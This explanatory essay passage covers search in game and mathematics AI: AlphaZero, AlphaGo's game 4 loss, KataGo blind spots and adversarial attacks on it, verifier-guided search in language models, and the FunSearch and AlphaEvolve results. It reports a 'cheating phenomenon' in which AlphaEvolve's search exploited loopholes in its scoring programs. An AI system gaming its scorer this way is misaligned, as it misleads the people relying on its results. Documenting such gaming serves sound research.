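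The ideas often go against what chess players learn about protecting the king and keeping valuable pieces. In one position, a grandmaster chose a natural bishop move to a central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. A few moves later it gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight, nine points for six by the usual count, with no immediate win in sight. The sacrifice works because the pawn move has weakened Black's king, and without that pawn move White would be lost. In another position, AlphaZero moved its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board, although most players would press the attack on Black's exposed king. Regrouping was the only plan that kept its advantage.

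Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of these concepts, three or four each. They first solved puzzles without help, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to them with no explanation in words, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
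| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this average a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Given these counts and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across the 13 concepts should be at least 0.3. If the results were as even as the counts allow, the average gain is still more than twice its standard error.

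A bigger problem is that the study did not test how the grandmasters would have done after studying other material. It did make this comparison for the AlphaZero student, which learned much less from random AlphaZero positions than from examples of the concept. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, the grandmasters may simply have started to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it less likely with players who routinely look for non-obvious ideas. They call the study a proof of concept. The grandmasters' comments, such as "something new" and "not natural", are perhaps better evidence than the novelty score that the ideas were unfamiliar.

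### New to people, ordinary for the program

All these discoveries lie within rules that people had fixed in advance. The programs' achievement was to judge the legal options better.

Whether a game program left its training distribution depends on the program. AlphaGo's human-trained policy gave Move 37 a very low but nonzero probability, and the rest of the system selected it anyway. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero trained only on their own play, which changed during training, so an idea that was rare at first could become routine. The teaching experiment offers limited evidence of this, since the earlier version of AlphaZero chose the later version's move in fewer than one in five of the positions for a concept.

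Silver describes self-play as millions of "micro discoveries" stacked on top of each other. Suppose a plan needs three moves in a row, and the policy at first gives each one a probability of 1%. The policy would play all three by chance once in a million tries. But if the search finds that the first move is good by itself, training can make that move common, and later searches will often start from the position after it. From there, the search has to find only one 1% move, the second, and the same can then happen with the third. The final plan may be far from anything the program played at the beginning, although no round of training had to find more than one unlikely move.

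This works only if each move shows some benefit before the next one becomes common, and the first move of a sacrifice often does not.

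## What does pruning miss, and when does the learned judge mislead?

A guided search can fail because it never examines the right option, or because its value function or verifier rates a bad option too highly. A larger search may examine options that a smaller one missed, but it also finds more options that the program overrates. AlphaGo's only loss to Lee Sedol involved both problems within ten moves.

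### Move 78

Lee had lost three games to AlphaGo when the fourth began on March 13, 2016, according to Fortune's *Korean player beats AlphaGo* (2016). On move 78 he played a wedge, a stone placed between two of the opponent's stones. Hassabis, quoted in WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016), said that AlphaGo made a mistake on move 79, when its value network still put its chance of winning at about 70%, and that the estimate "dived" only on move 87. AlphaGo later resigned.

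A player in the online discussion *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* reported that Hassabis said AlphaGo had given the wedge a probability of less than 1 in 10,000. This is second-hand, and the player was not sure that the figure came from the policy network. If it did, the wedge had about the same prior as AlphaGo's own Move 37, but it was harder for the search to reach. Every simulation starts from the position on the board, where Move 37 was an option, but only some simulations reached the position where the wedge was possible, because it was a reply to AlphaGo's next move. The number of simulations that must pass through a position before the search tries an improbable move grows as 1/*P*², so AlphaGo probably explored the wedge little or not at all before Lee played it.

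A low prior cannot explain the next eight moves, because the wedge was already on the board and AlphaGo no longer had to predict it. AlphaGo may have had a good reply. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016), a player noted that two professional commentators could not make the wedge work against correct play, though the Chinese professional Gu Li had reportedly called it divine. If there was a good reply, AlphaGo missed it, and its value network's evaluation did not reflect the danger until move 87.

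After the game, David Silver told reporters that because AlphaGo learned from self-play, "it's hard to say when and where holes in its knowledge will occur" (quoted by beSUCCESS).

### Blind spots in KataGo

KataGo's developers have documented such holes and tried to close them. Their documentation gives three positions in which an older network gave the correct moves priors of 0.11%, 0.03% and 0.008%. With the gap of 0.1 and exploration constant of 1.5 from the earlier example, a search would first try these moves after about 3,700, 49,000 and 690,000 visits, respectively.

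The random noise that AlphaZero adds during training is meant to catch blind-spot moves. On an empty Go board, this roughly amounts to picking 11 of the 361 points at random and giving each a prior of about 2.5%, so any particular blind-spot move gets this boost in only about 3% of searches. KataGo's developers noticed that blind-spot moves, though their priors are low, nearly always have higher priors than most legal moves, many of which are pointless. They therefore spread half of the noise evenly and concentrate the other half on moves whose priors stand out. If 36 moves stood out, each would receive noise about five times as often as before. The developers call the evidence for this method only suggestive, because they lacked the resources for controlled tests.

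KataGo also flattens the priors in the current position. Early in the game, it raises them to the power 0.8 and rescales them to add up to 1, which can lift a prior of 0.008% to at most about 0.05%. When a search result differs sharply from the priors, KataGo includes that position more often in the training data. The developers count this last change among the larger improvements in their training.

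None of this helps with positions that never come up in self-play, so people have to supply them. In *Go lives*, Lantz describes an online community that collects positions KataGo misreads so that the program can train on them. KataGo's *Extra Networks* lists an October 2023 network for 9 × 9 boards that trained for a few months on varied positions, including large trees of positions that the main networks had badly misjudged.

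One case suggests that self-play alone would not have fixed these errors. Older programs badly handled the "flying dagger", a complicated opening sequence in the corner. KataGo's developers corrected the weakness with hand-made training positions, but according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website of game records, it seems to have reappeared in a professional-level network trained without those positions.

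Further training can also introduce blind spots. A Go forum member, sunshower, reported that a leading KataGo network still chose a losing move after more than 500,000 simulations, although the final network of an earlier training run had no trouble with the position.

### Penrose's chess positions

The physicist Roger Penrose proposed a chess position that is a draw, even though Black seems certain to win. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops, while White has only a king and four pawns. Locked pawns shut in the queen and rooks, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White can keep moving the king from one light square to another.

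In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) collected 53 positions of this kind, including variations on two by Penrose, and called them the Penrose set. To solve a position, the program has to search it and then estimate the result to within 0.25 of the true value, on a scale where 0 is a loss, 0.5 a draw and 1 a win. It does not have to find a particular move, so the set mainly tests the value function. Their four other puzzle sets test whether the program finds the right moves.

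"Diversifying AI: Towards Creative Chess with AlphaZero" starts from the suspicion that a single AlphaZero settles on one good way of playing and misses what other good players would notice. The paper replaces it with a team of ten players that share one network, with an extra input that specifies which player the network is playing as. Nine of the players receive one reward for winning and another for putting their pieces on different squares from the most similar teammate. The tenth, player 0, is rewarded only for winning. Together, the ten play the same number of training games as a single AlphaZero.

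For each puzzle, every player runs its own search of 100 million simulations, and a selection rule then chooses one player's answer. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Puzzle set | AlphaZero | Player 0 | Team with selection rule | At least one player right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose (53 positions) | 45.3 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 |
| Challenge (15) | 30.0 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 53.3 |
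| Hard Talkchess (200) | 66.0 | 68.4 | 77.6 | 84.2 |
| Lichess (560) | 93.7 | 96.1 | 97.8 | 98.6 |
| Strategic Test Suite (1,088) | 97.0 | 96.8 | 97.2 | 99.4 |

On the Penrose set, AlphaZero got 24 positions right and the team got about 26. Player 0 alone did as well as the team, so choosing among the ten players added nothing there, and any benefit came from training as part of a team. Choosing among players helped most clearly on Hard Talkchess, a set of puzzles that computer-chess enthusiasts had found difficult for programs. Zahavy and colleagues trained only one team and one AlphaZero at this scale, so small differences may be due to chance.

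The team also uses ten times as much computation per puzzle. In a smaller experiment on the Lichess puzzles, a group of different players solved more puzzles than player 0 did with the same number of repeated searches, which suggests that the variety itself helped.

In another experiment, the researchers let AlphaZero start half of its training games from the puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions. Its score on the Penrose set rose from 3.6% to 96.2%. (This was a weaker version of AlphaZero, and the 3.6% is hard to reconcile with the roughly 41% reported for a similar version elsewhere in the paper. The two tests may have allowed different margins of error.) When they trained it on part of the Penrose set and tested it on 17 other positions, many of them variations of the training positions, it solved 15. But when all 17 test positions were based on a Penrose position it had not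 trained on, it solved only two. The search can solve these positions once training covers their type, but what the network learns from one type hardly carries over to another.

Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a similar method in Go. In one training run, about 70% of KataGo's games started from positions in a single very hard problem, including some from lines people had tried as solutions. KataGo had to learn the best moves by playing the positions out.

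Pruning less may also help. Crystal is a version of Stockfish that prunes less aggressively and has special code for positions that one side cannot break into. With two minutes per position, it solved 54.5% of the Penrose set, while Stockfish 15 solved 42.3%. With 20 minutes, the figures were 58.5% and 56.6%. The comparison does not separate the effect of lighter pruning from that of the special code.

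### The optimizer's curse

For 84.2% of the Hard Talkchess puzzles, at least one player found the solution, but the selection rule chose a correct answer for only 77.6%. Zahavy and colleagues' rule considers the players whose value estimates are close to the highest and chooses the one with the lowest estimate, rather than the one with the highest. They explain that this is meant to reduce overestimation, because the highest of several uncertain estimates is likely to be too high.

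Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose a program scores candidates that each have a true value of 0, and every score contains a random error from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score among 1,000 candidates will average about 3.2, and among a million about 4.9. The table shows how often one added candidate with a true value of 3, scored with the same kind of error, gets the highest score.

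| Worthless candidates | Average score of the best of them | Chance that the real find scores highest |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 21% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.5% |

The larger search examines the real find but usually buries it under overrated candidates.

This does not always happen. If one candidate in 1,000 is good, a million candidates include about 1,000 good ones, and the best of those will score about 6.2, well above the best worthless candidate. More search does harm when the share of good candidates falls as the search grows. That is likely if a good policy proposes its best ideas first, or if the problem has only one solution.

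Scoring each candidate several times and averaging the scores also helps if the errors are independent. Averaging four scores reduces the standard deviation to 0.5, and the real find then outscores all of a million worthless candidates about 86% of the time. Monte Carlo tree search gets some of this benefit because it averages evaluations, but not when the network misjudges all the positions in the same way.

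### Beating Go programs without playing well

An opponent can look for positions that the value function overrates. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary's training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

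In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Amateurs can beat the adversary, so it does not win by being better at Go.

More search helped KataGo, but not enough.

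| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

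KataGo's confidence suggests that the main problem is the value function rather than a low prior on the saving move. The value function misjudges position after position while the ring is still on the board, so averaging its estimates does little good. The search reliably detects the danger only when it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture.

One member of the research team, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose.

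From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a later KataGo network, even at 32 visits per move. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits per move, and seven of 40 at 100,000.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences with newly trained adversaries:

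- They attacked KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had trained on far more of these positions.
- They ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo.
- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe, and that this test might fail for large groups.

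| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions (2023 network) | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions (2024 network) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Newly trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of training | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
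| Transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This attack uses no ring and also becomes less effective as KataGo searches more.

Extra search nearly eliminated one attack, but others still worked at 16 times as many visits. The defences made attacks harder, but Tseng and colleagues always found one that worked, usually with much less computation than the defence had taken. They ruled out convolutional networks as the cause and suspect self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself may settle on a way of judging groups that neither side ever challenges. KataGo's main training run switched to transformers in August 2026, but Tseng and colleagues' experiment suggests that this alone will not remove the weakness.

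A larger search can correct many errors when no opponent is looking for them. KataGo's developer notes a variation that the program misjudges in live analysis. The much larger search that built KataGo's opening book, a collection of analysed openings, found and corrected the error.

### Imperfect verifiers in language models

Language models have similar problems when a learned verifier guides their search. The model writes several versions of the next step, the verifier scores the partial solutions, and only the highest-scoring ones continue. A simple alternative is repeated sampling, where the model writes many complete solutions independently.

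*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares verifier-guided search with repeated sampling on mathematics problems. Guided search did better with few samples, but its lead shrank as the number grew and was gone by about 16. Generating more candidates at each step did not help and sometimes made the results worse. The effect was stronger on hard problems and on problems unlike those in the verifier's training data, where guidance would be most useful.

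Hard pruning with a fallible verifier can make a search miss solutions that independent sampling would find. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts. Sixteen independent attempts will include a correct solution 81% of the time, and 64 attempts 99.9% of the time. A guided search may need only four attempts if the verifier scores the right approach highly. But if the verifier consistently ranks that approach below several wrong ones, the search discards it early every time, and more compute only produces more versions of the wrong approaches.

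Repeated sampling keeps the right solution, but something still has to pick it out. With an exact verifier, a program can keep sampling until a solution passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that for programming and many reasoning tasks, the available verifiers are imperfect. They may be unit tests, which run a program on a few sample inputs, or other language models acting as judges. Both accept some wrong answers.

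These false positives limit the accuracy of resampling, however many attempts the program makes. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is correct and *f* the chance that a wrong answer passes, and suppose that correct answers always pass. The first answer to pass is then correct with probability

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) · *f*)

If a judge passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, an answer that passes has about a 95% chance of being right on a problem that the model solves half the time. That chance falls to 17% on a problem the model solves once in 100 attempts, and to 2% on one it solves once in 1,000. More attempts make it more likely that some answer will pass, but not that a passing answer will be right.

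A stronger model doesn't necessarily solve this. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong answers from stronger models pass a fixed check more often, so it recommends measuring a verifier's error rate again whenever the model changes. For example, if the share of answers that are correct (*p*) rises from 50% to 60%, but the share of wrong answers that pass the check (*f*) doubles from 5% to 10%, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls slightly, from 95% to 94%.

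Adding more judges can also make errors more likely if the judges share blind spots. Suppose each judge accepts a certain type of wrong answer 60% of the time. A majority of three judges accepts it 65% of the time, and a majority of 25 accepts it about 85% of the time, because majority voting favors the verdict that each judge is already more likely to give.

### Searching without an objective

A value function can mislead a search even if it measures exactly what its designer intended. Lehman and Stanley showed this with simulated maze robots controlled by small neural networks. An evolutionary search randomly changed the networks and kept the more successful ones. The usual score was how close a robot ended up to the exit. In the harder of their mazes, the direct route led into dead ends near the exit, and the real route first led away from it, so the score could favor robots stuck in dead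 ends over robots that had started along the real route.

Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the exit and rewards a robot for ending up somewhere new. A robot's novelty is its average distance from the *k* nearest end points of other robots, past and present:

*novelty*(*x*) = (1/*k*) · Σ *distance*(*x*, *μ*<sub>*i*</sub>)

where *x* is the robot's end point and *μ*<sub>1</sub> to *μ*<sub>*k*</sub> are the nearest others. Once many robots have ended up in a dead end, another one there scores close to zero. To score well, a robot has to reach a part of the maze that the others have not, and one of them eventually reaches the exit.

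In the hard maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. The search that rewarded closeness to the exit succeeded in only 3, no better than selecting robots at random, which succeeded in 4.

The maze suits novelty search because it is small and enclosed. If we divide it into a grid of 30 × 30 squares, a robot can end up in only 900 places, and a search for new ones will soon have tried most of them. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could keep reaching new places by wandering farther away, and novelty search rarely found the exit. A candidate with 20 independent features and ten possible values for each can take 10<sup>20</sup> forms, nearly all of them useless. Somebody also has to decide which differences count, because a search for proofs that rewarded any new text could keep producing nonsense forever.

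Quality-diversity methods combine the two kinds of reward. In MAP-Elites, a well-known version, the designer chooses a few features and divides the possible candidates into cells by those features. The program picks a candidate from one cell, changes it at random and scores the result. The new candidate takes the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring candidate. In the maze, a robot stuck near the exit competes only with others that end up in the same area, so it cannot displace one that has set off in the right direction. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for programs, also keeps a varied population for this reason.

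Zahavy and colleagues used a different version of the diversity reward for their chess team. It pushes two similar players apart until their average piece placements differ by a chosen amount, where it falls to zero. Beyond that, it turns negative and draws them back together, so players cannot gain more reward by moving ever further apart at the expense of good chess.

Samuel's separate list of promising sacrifices in checkers was a simple form of the same idea, since sacrifices no longer had to compete with moves that looked better immediately. Like that list, quality-diversity methods spend effort on worthless candidates. This effort grows quickly with the number of features, since six features with ten levels each make a million cells. The methods are still vulnerable to a noisy score, because a candidate that scores high by luck can keep its cell until the program tests it again.

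## Does search find new mathematical objects when every candidate can be scored?

Many mathematical questions ask for an object that is as large, small or evenly spread as possible, and a short program can measure that exactly. To score a packing of circles, for example, the program checks that no two circles overlap and adds up their radii. Because the score contains no errors, a candidate can't mislead the search by scoring high by luck. Anything that beats the published record is a real improvement, even if nearly all of a model's proposals are bad.

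The model's contribution is harder to judge. Computers were finding record packings and graphs by trial and improvement long before neural networks were useful for this, so when a system with a learned component sets a record, that component may have contributed little.

### Building an object step by step

In 2021 the mathematician Adam Zsolt Wagner used reinforcement learning to look for counterexamples to conjectures about graphs, which are networks of vertices joined by edges. Ju and Dong (2026), in *AI for Mathematics*, describe this as one of the pioneering uses of machine learning for this purpose. The program writes a graph as a string of zeros and ones, with one digit for each possible edge. A neural network chooses the digits in order, with probabilities that depend on the digits already chosen. The program needs no examples from people. In each round it generates many graphs, keeps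 the small fraction with the best scores and trains the network to make the choices in those graphs more likely.

One of the conjectures was that in every connected graph with *n* vertices (*n* ≥ 3), the largest eigenvalue plus the matching number is at least √(*n* − 1) + 1. The matching number is the largest number of edges that can be chosen so that no two share an endpoint. If each vertex is given a positive number so that its neighbours' numbers always add up to the same multiple of its own, that multiple is the largest eigenvalue.

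Wagner's program found a counterexample with 19 vertices. We can check one such graph by hand. It has two hubs, each joined to eight outer vertices of its own, and a middle vertex joined to both hubs. We assign 1 to each outer vertex, √10 to each hub and 2 to the middle vertex. The neighbours of a hub then add up to 8 + 2 = 10, which is √10 times the hub's own number. The same holds at every other vertex, so the graph's largest eigenvalue is √10. Every edge touches one of the two hubs, so the matching number is 2. The eigenvalue and the matching number add up to √10 + 2, or about 5.16, which is below the conjectured minimum of √18 + 1, or about 5.24.

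With 19 vertices there are 171 possible edges, and so 2<sup>171</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>51</sup>, strings to choose from. But this graph is a tree, meaning that it contains no loops, and there are only 317,955 different trees with 19 vertices. A mathematician who thought to look among trees could have checked them all by computer, but the learned search found the graph without being told to look there.

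AlphaTensor, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, searched for ways to multiply matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) with fewer multiplications. The usual method needs eight multiplications for two 2 × 2 matrices, but Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 that needs seven. The same method works on large matrices if you cut them into blocks and treat each block as an entry. Multiplying two blocks takes far more work than adding them, so removing one multiplication saves work overall even if it requires many extra additions.

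Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, explain how DeepMind turned the search for matrix multiplication schemes into a game for a program based on AlphaZero. The position is a three-dimensional table of numbers that records which products of entries the scheme still has to account for. A move adds one multiplication to the scheme and subtracts its contribution from the table. The game ends when only zeros remain, and the reward is higher for fewer moves. For 4 × 4 matrices in binary arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0, there are about 2.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> possible moves at every turn, compared with about 250 in Go. The network therefore has to generate moves as well as rank them. It learned from its own games and from artificial ones, which the program made by adding up random multiplications so each had a known solution.

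AlphaTensor found a scheme for multiplying 4 × 4 binary matrices with 47 multiplications, compared with 49 when Strassen's method is used twice. For 5 × 5 binary matrices, it found a scheme with 96. Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer soon found one with 95, using a random walk with no learned part. Their program takes two multiplications that share a factor and rewrites them as two others with the same total. It repeats this many times, and occasionally two multiplications merge into one.

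### Searching among programs

FunSearch, a 2023 system from Google DeepMind, searches for programs that build a mathematical object rather than searching for the object directly. Its best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of strings of *n* digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three strings have digits that are all the same or all different in every position. With *n* = 4, the strings correspond to the cards in the game Set, and the largest possible collection without a "set" has 20 cards. With *n* = 8, there are 6,561 strings, and the largest known cap set had 496 of them until FunSearch found one with 512.

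The 6,561 strings can form about 10<sup>1975</sup> different collections. FunSearch searches only those that a short function can describe. The function gives each string a priority, and a fixed program goes through the strings from the highest priority down, adding each one unless it would complete a forbidden triple. Every function therefore produces a valid cap set. FunSearch gives a language model a few of the best functions from a pool, and the model writes a new one. The program measures the resulting set, and FunSearch adds good functions to the pool.

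*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons why searching among programs that produce an object might work better than changing the object directly. Many of the best objects in mathematics have short descriptions, while the countless mediocre ones that trap an ordinary search often do not. Even if a problem has only one best object, many different programs can produce it. Searching among programs filters out objects that lack short descriptions, so it may miss the best object if that object lacks one.

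PatternBoost (2024) works directly on the objects. A hand-written local search makes small changes to a collection of objects and keeps the improvements. A transformer then trains on the best objects and generates similar ones, which become starting points for more local search. This loop disproved a 30-year-old conjecture about the smallest number of edges of a *d*-dimensional cube one can keep so that any two corners are still at most *d* steps apart. For *d* = 6, the conjectured minimum was 82 of the 192 edges, and PatternBoost found a way to keep only 81.

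AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches over programs, as FunSearch did. FunSearch changed one function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small language model. AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples from a stronger model. Georgiev and colleagues mostly used it in what they call search mode, where it evolves programs that themselves search for mathematical objects. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, so one slow call to the language model can start a fast search through millions of candidates. Programs that make large, rough improvements may do best at first, and later ones may specialise in fine adjustments.

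The language model thus does roughly what Samuel did for checkers: it writes heuristics, which ordinary code then uses to search.

### The scheme with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a scheme for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices. The usual method needs 64 multiplications, and Strassen's method needs 49 when applied recursively. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports a scheme that needs 48 for complex matrices and calls it the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in this setting in 56 years.

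Each multiplication in a scheme has 48 coefficients. Of these, 16 determine how to combine the entries of the first matrix, 16 do the same for the second, and 16 determine where the product goes. A scheme with 48 multiplications is therefore a list of 2,304 numbers that must satisfy 4,096 equations exactly. According to Google DeepMind (2025), AlphaEvolve started from the skeleton of a program that adjusts coefficients step by step to reduce the error, and improved that program through 15 mutations. The improved program, rather than the language model itself, then found the coefficients.

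Saving one multiplication in 49 is a gain of 2%, but the gain compounds if the entries are themselves matrices. A matrix with 1,024 rows and columns splits into 4 × 4 blocks five times over. That takes 48<sup>5</sup>, or about 255 million, multiplications instead of 49<sup>5</sup>, or about 282 million, which is a saving of 10%. (Theorists know methods that grow more slowly still, but they pay off only for matrices far too large to use.)

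For ordinary numbers, 48 multiplications had been enough since 1968, when Shmuel Winograd published a different trick. To multiply a row *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>4</sub> by a column *b*<sub>1</sub>, …, *b*<sub>4</sub>, one can compute

(*a*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>)(*a*<sub>2</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>) + (*a*<sub>3</sub> + *b*<sub>4</sub>)(*a*<sub>4</sub> + *b*<sub>3</sub>) − *a*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> − *a*<sub>3</sub>*a*<sub>4</sub> − *b*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub> − *b*<sub>3</sub>*b*<sub>4</sub>

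The first two products are different for each of the 16 entries of the result, which makes 32 multiplications. The last four depend only on the row or only on the column, so one can compute them once and reuse them, which adds 16. But the trick assumes that *a*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub> equals *b*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub>, which is true for numbers but generally not for matrices, so it does not work on blocks. AlphaEvolve's scheme does work on blocks, and the claim that it is the first improvement since Strassen depends on that difference.

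People later improved on the scheme. The original can also multiply real matrices, according to a table quoted in the forum thread *New 4x4 algorithm found*, but its intermediate steps use complex numbers. One complex multiplication takes at least three real ones, so the original scheme saved nothing for real matrices. A catalogue of such schemes at the University of Lille gives 48 multiplications as the best known count, and lists a later variant by Jean-Guillaume Dumas and others that also needs 48 but uses no complex coefficients.

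### Sixty-seven problems

A single record could come from a lucky choice of problem, so Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Wagner and Terence Tao tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, geometry, combinatorics and number theory, and reported all the results, including the failures. AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Some of the problems were already solved, so AlphaEvolve could at best match the known result on those.

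Gómez-Serrano told Quanta that an expert in the right area might have got any one of these results in a few months. The four mathematicians, who were not experts in many of the areas, usually needed a day or two with AlphaEvolve. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. The specialists studied in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) took longer, spending many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

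Much of that effort goes into making the scoring program measure what the mathematicians meant, because the search exploits any gap between the two. Georgiev and colleagues call this a "cheating phenomenon". Some loopholes arose because the scoring program tested a condition only at certain points when it should hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the program checks it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function −sin²(100π*x*) passes because it is zero at every point checked, but it is negative everywhere between them. Other loopholes arose when the scoring relied on answers from a cheap language model.

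A smooth score also helped. In one problem, the aim was to arrange cylinders so that each touches all the others. A score based on the distances between cylinders led to better results faster than a count of touching pairs, which doesn't reward near misses. Exact scoring is weakest as a test of search when the score is correct but doesn't indicate which changes would bring a candidate closer to a solution.

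One experiment shows that a search can improve greatly when the language model is told that a better result is possible. The experiment looked for small Nikodym sets in a grid of *q* × *q* points where arithmetic wraps around. A set is Nikodym if every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. When *q* is a square number, published constructions leave out about *q*<sup>3/2</sup> points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only around *q* log *q*. For *q* = 101², or 10,201, that is about 94,000 points instead of a million, ignoring constant factors. Georgiev and colleagues then repeated the experiment, but told the model that a set of the smaller size was possible. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of *q*<sup>3/2</sup> points, and it later matched the published size in several ways.

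The hint gave only the size of the answer, not a construction. The model could evidently already write the better programs, but the search had not found them without the hint. For an open problem, nobody can be certain that such a hint is right.

### Training during the search

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve the language model stays fixed, and only the programs in its prompt change. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul et al., 2026) introduced TTT-Discover, which also trains the model while it works on a single problem. The training favours the one best solution over a good average, since a record needs only one. One of the problems it worked on was Erdős's minimum overlap problem, which is to split the numbers from 1 to 2*n* into two sets of equal size so that the most common difference between a member of one and a member of the other occurs as few times as possible. With an open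 model and a few hundred dollars of computing per problem, TTT-Discover lowered the bound from AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 to 0.380876, a reduction of about 0.013%.

*Flow-Based Extremal Mathematical Structure Discovery* (Bérczi, Hashemi and Klüver, 2026) describes a limit of this kind of training in its own system, FlowBoost. If the training examples have a distribution *q*(*x*) and training weights each one by *w*(*x*), the model learns a distribution proportional to *w*(*x*)*q*(*x*). Suppose one arrangement in 1,000 is good and gets ten times the weight of the others. The share of good arrangements rises to about 1% after one round, 9% after two and 50% after three. But if an arrangement never appears among the examples, its *q*(*x*) is zero, so its share stays at zero however good it is.

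FlowBoost therefore adds exploration from outside the model. A local search first produces good arrangements of points or circles. The best of these are used to train a flow model, a network that learns to move random points gradually into good positions. The program then shifts the model's arrangements in directions that reduce overlaps, repairs them and scores them. It trains the model further on the results, giving more weight to those with high scores. Finally, local search refines every arrangement. The table compares the best result in the initial training data, which came from local search alone, with the best result after the flow model was added. Higher is better in every row.

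| Problem | Local search alone | With the flow model | Earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square, sum of radii | 2.635809 | 2.635809 | at least 2.635 |
| 32 circles in a square, sum of radii | 2.939349 | 2.939349 | at least 2.937 |
| 13 points in a square, smallest triangle | 0.02573 | 0.02593 | 0.0270 |
| 15 points in a square, smallest triangle | 0.01849 | 0.01875 | 0.0211 |
| 31 spheres in 12 dimensions, smallest distance | 0.673721 | 0.673819 | – |

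Bérczi and colleagues say that FlowBoost beat AlphaEvolve's results, which are the earlier ones in the first two rows. With 26 circles, the difference may just be rounding in AlphaEvolve's figure. With 32, the improvement looks real, but the packing was already in the data from local search. The flow model made near-record packings more common but did not produce a better one.

It did lead to better results in the last three rows, though the triangle results remain below the best known. Even in those rows, the table does not isolate the effect of learning, because every arrangement from the model also went through another round of local search. A fair comparison would give local search alone the same extra time.

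### How much does the learned part contribute?

A later study of PatternBoost comes closer to answering this. In *Towards Learning-Guided Discovery of Extremal Geometric Constructions*, Ajwani, Carroll and colleagues (2026) applied it to three geometry problems and recorded which part of the loop produced each improvement. Their main success was on stabbing squares, where the task is to find the fewest horizontal and vertical lines needed to pass through every square in a given set of equal-sized squares.

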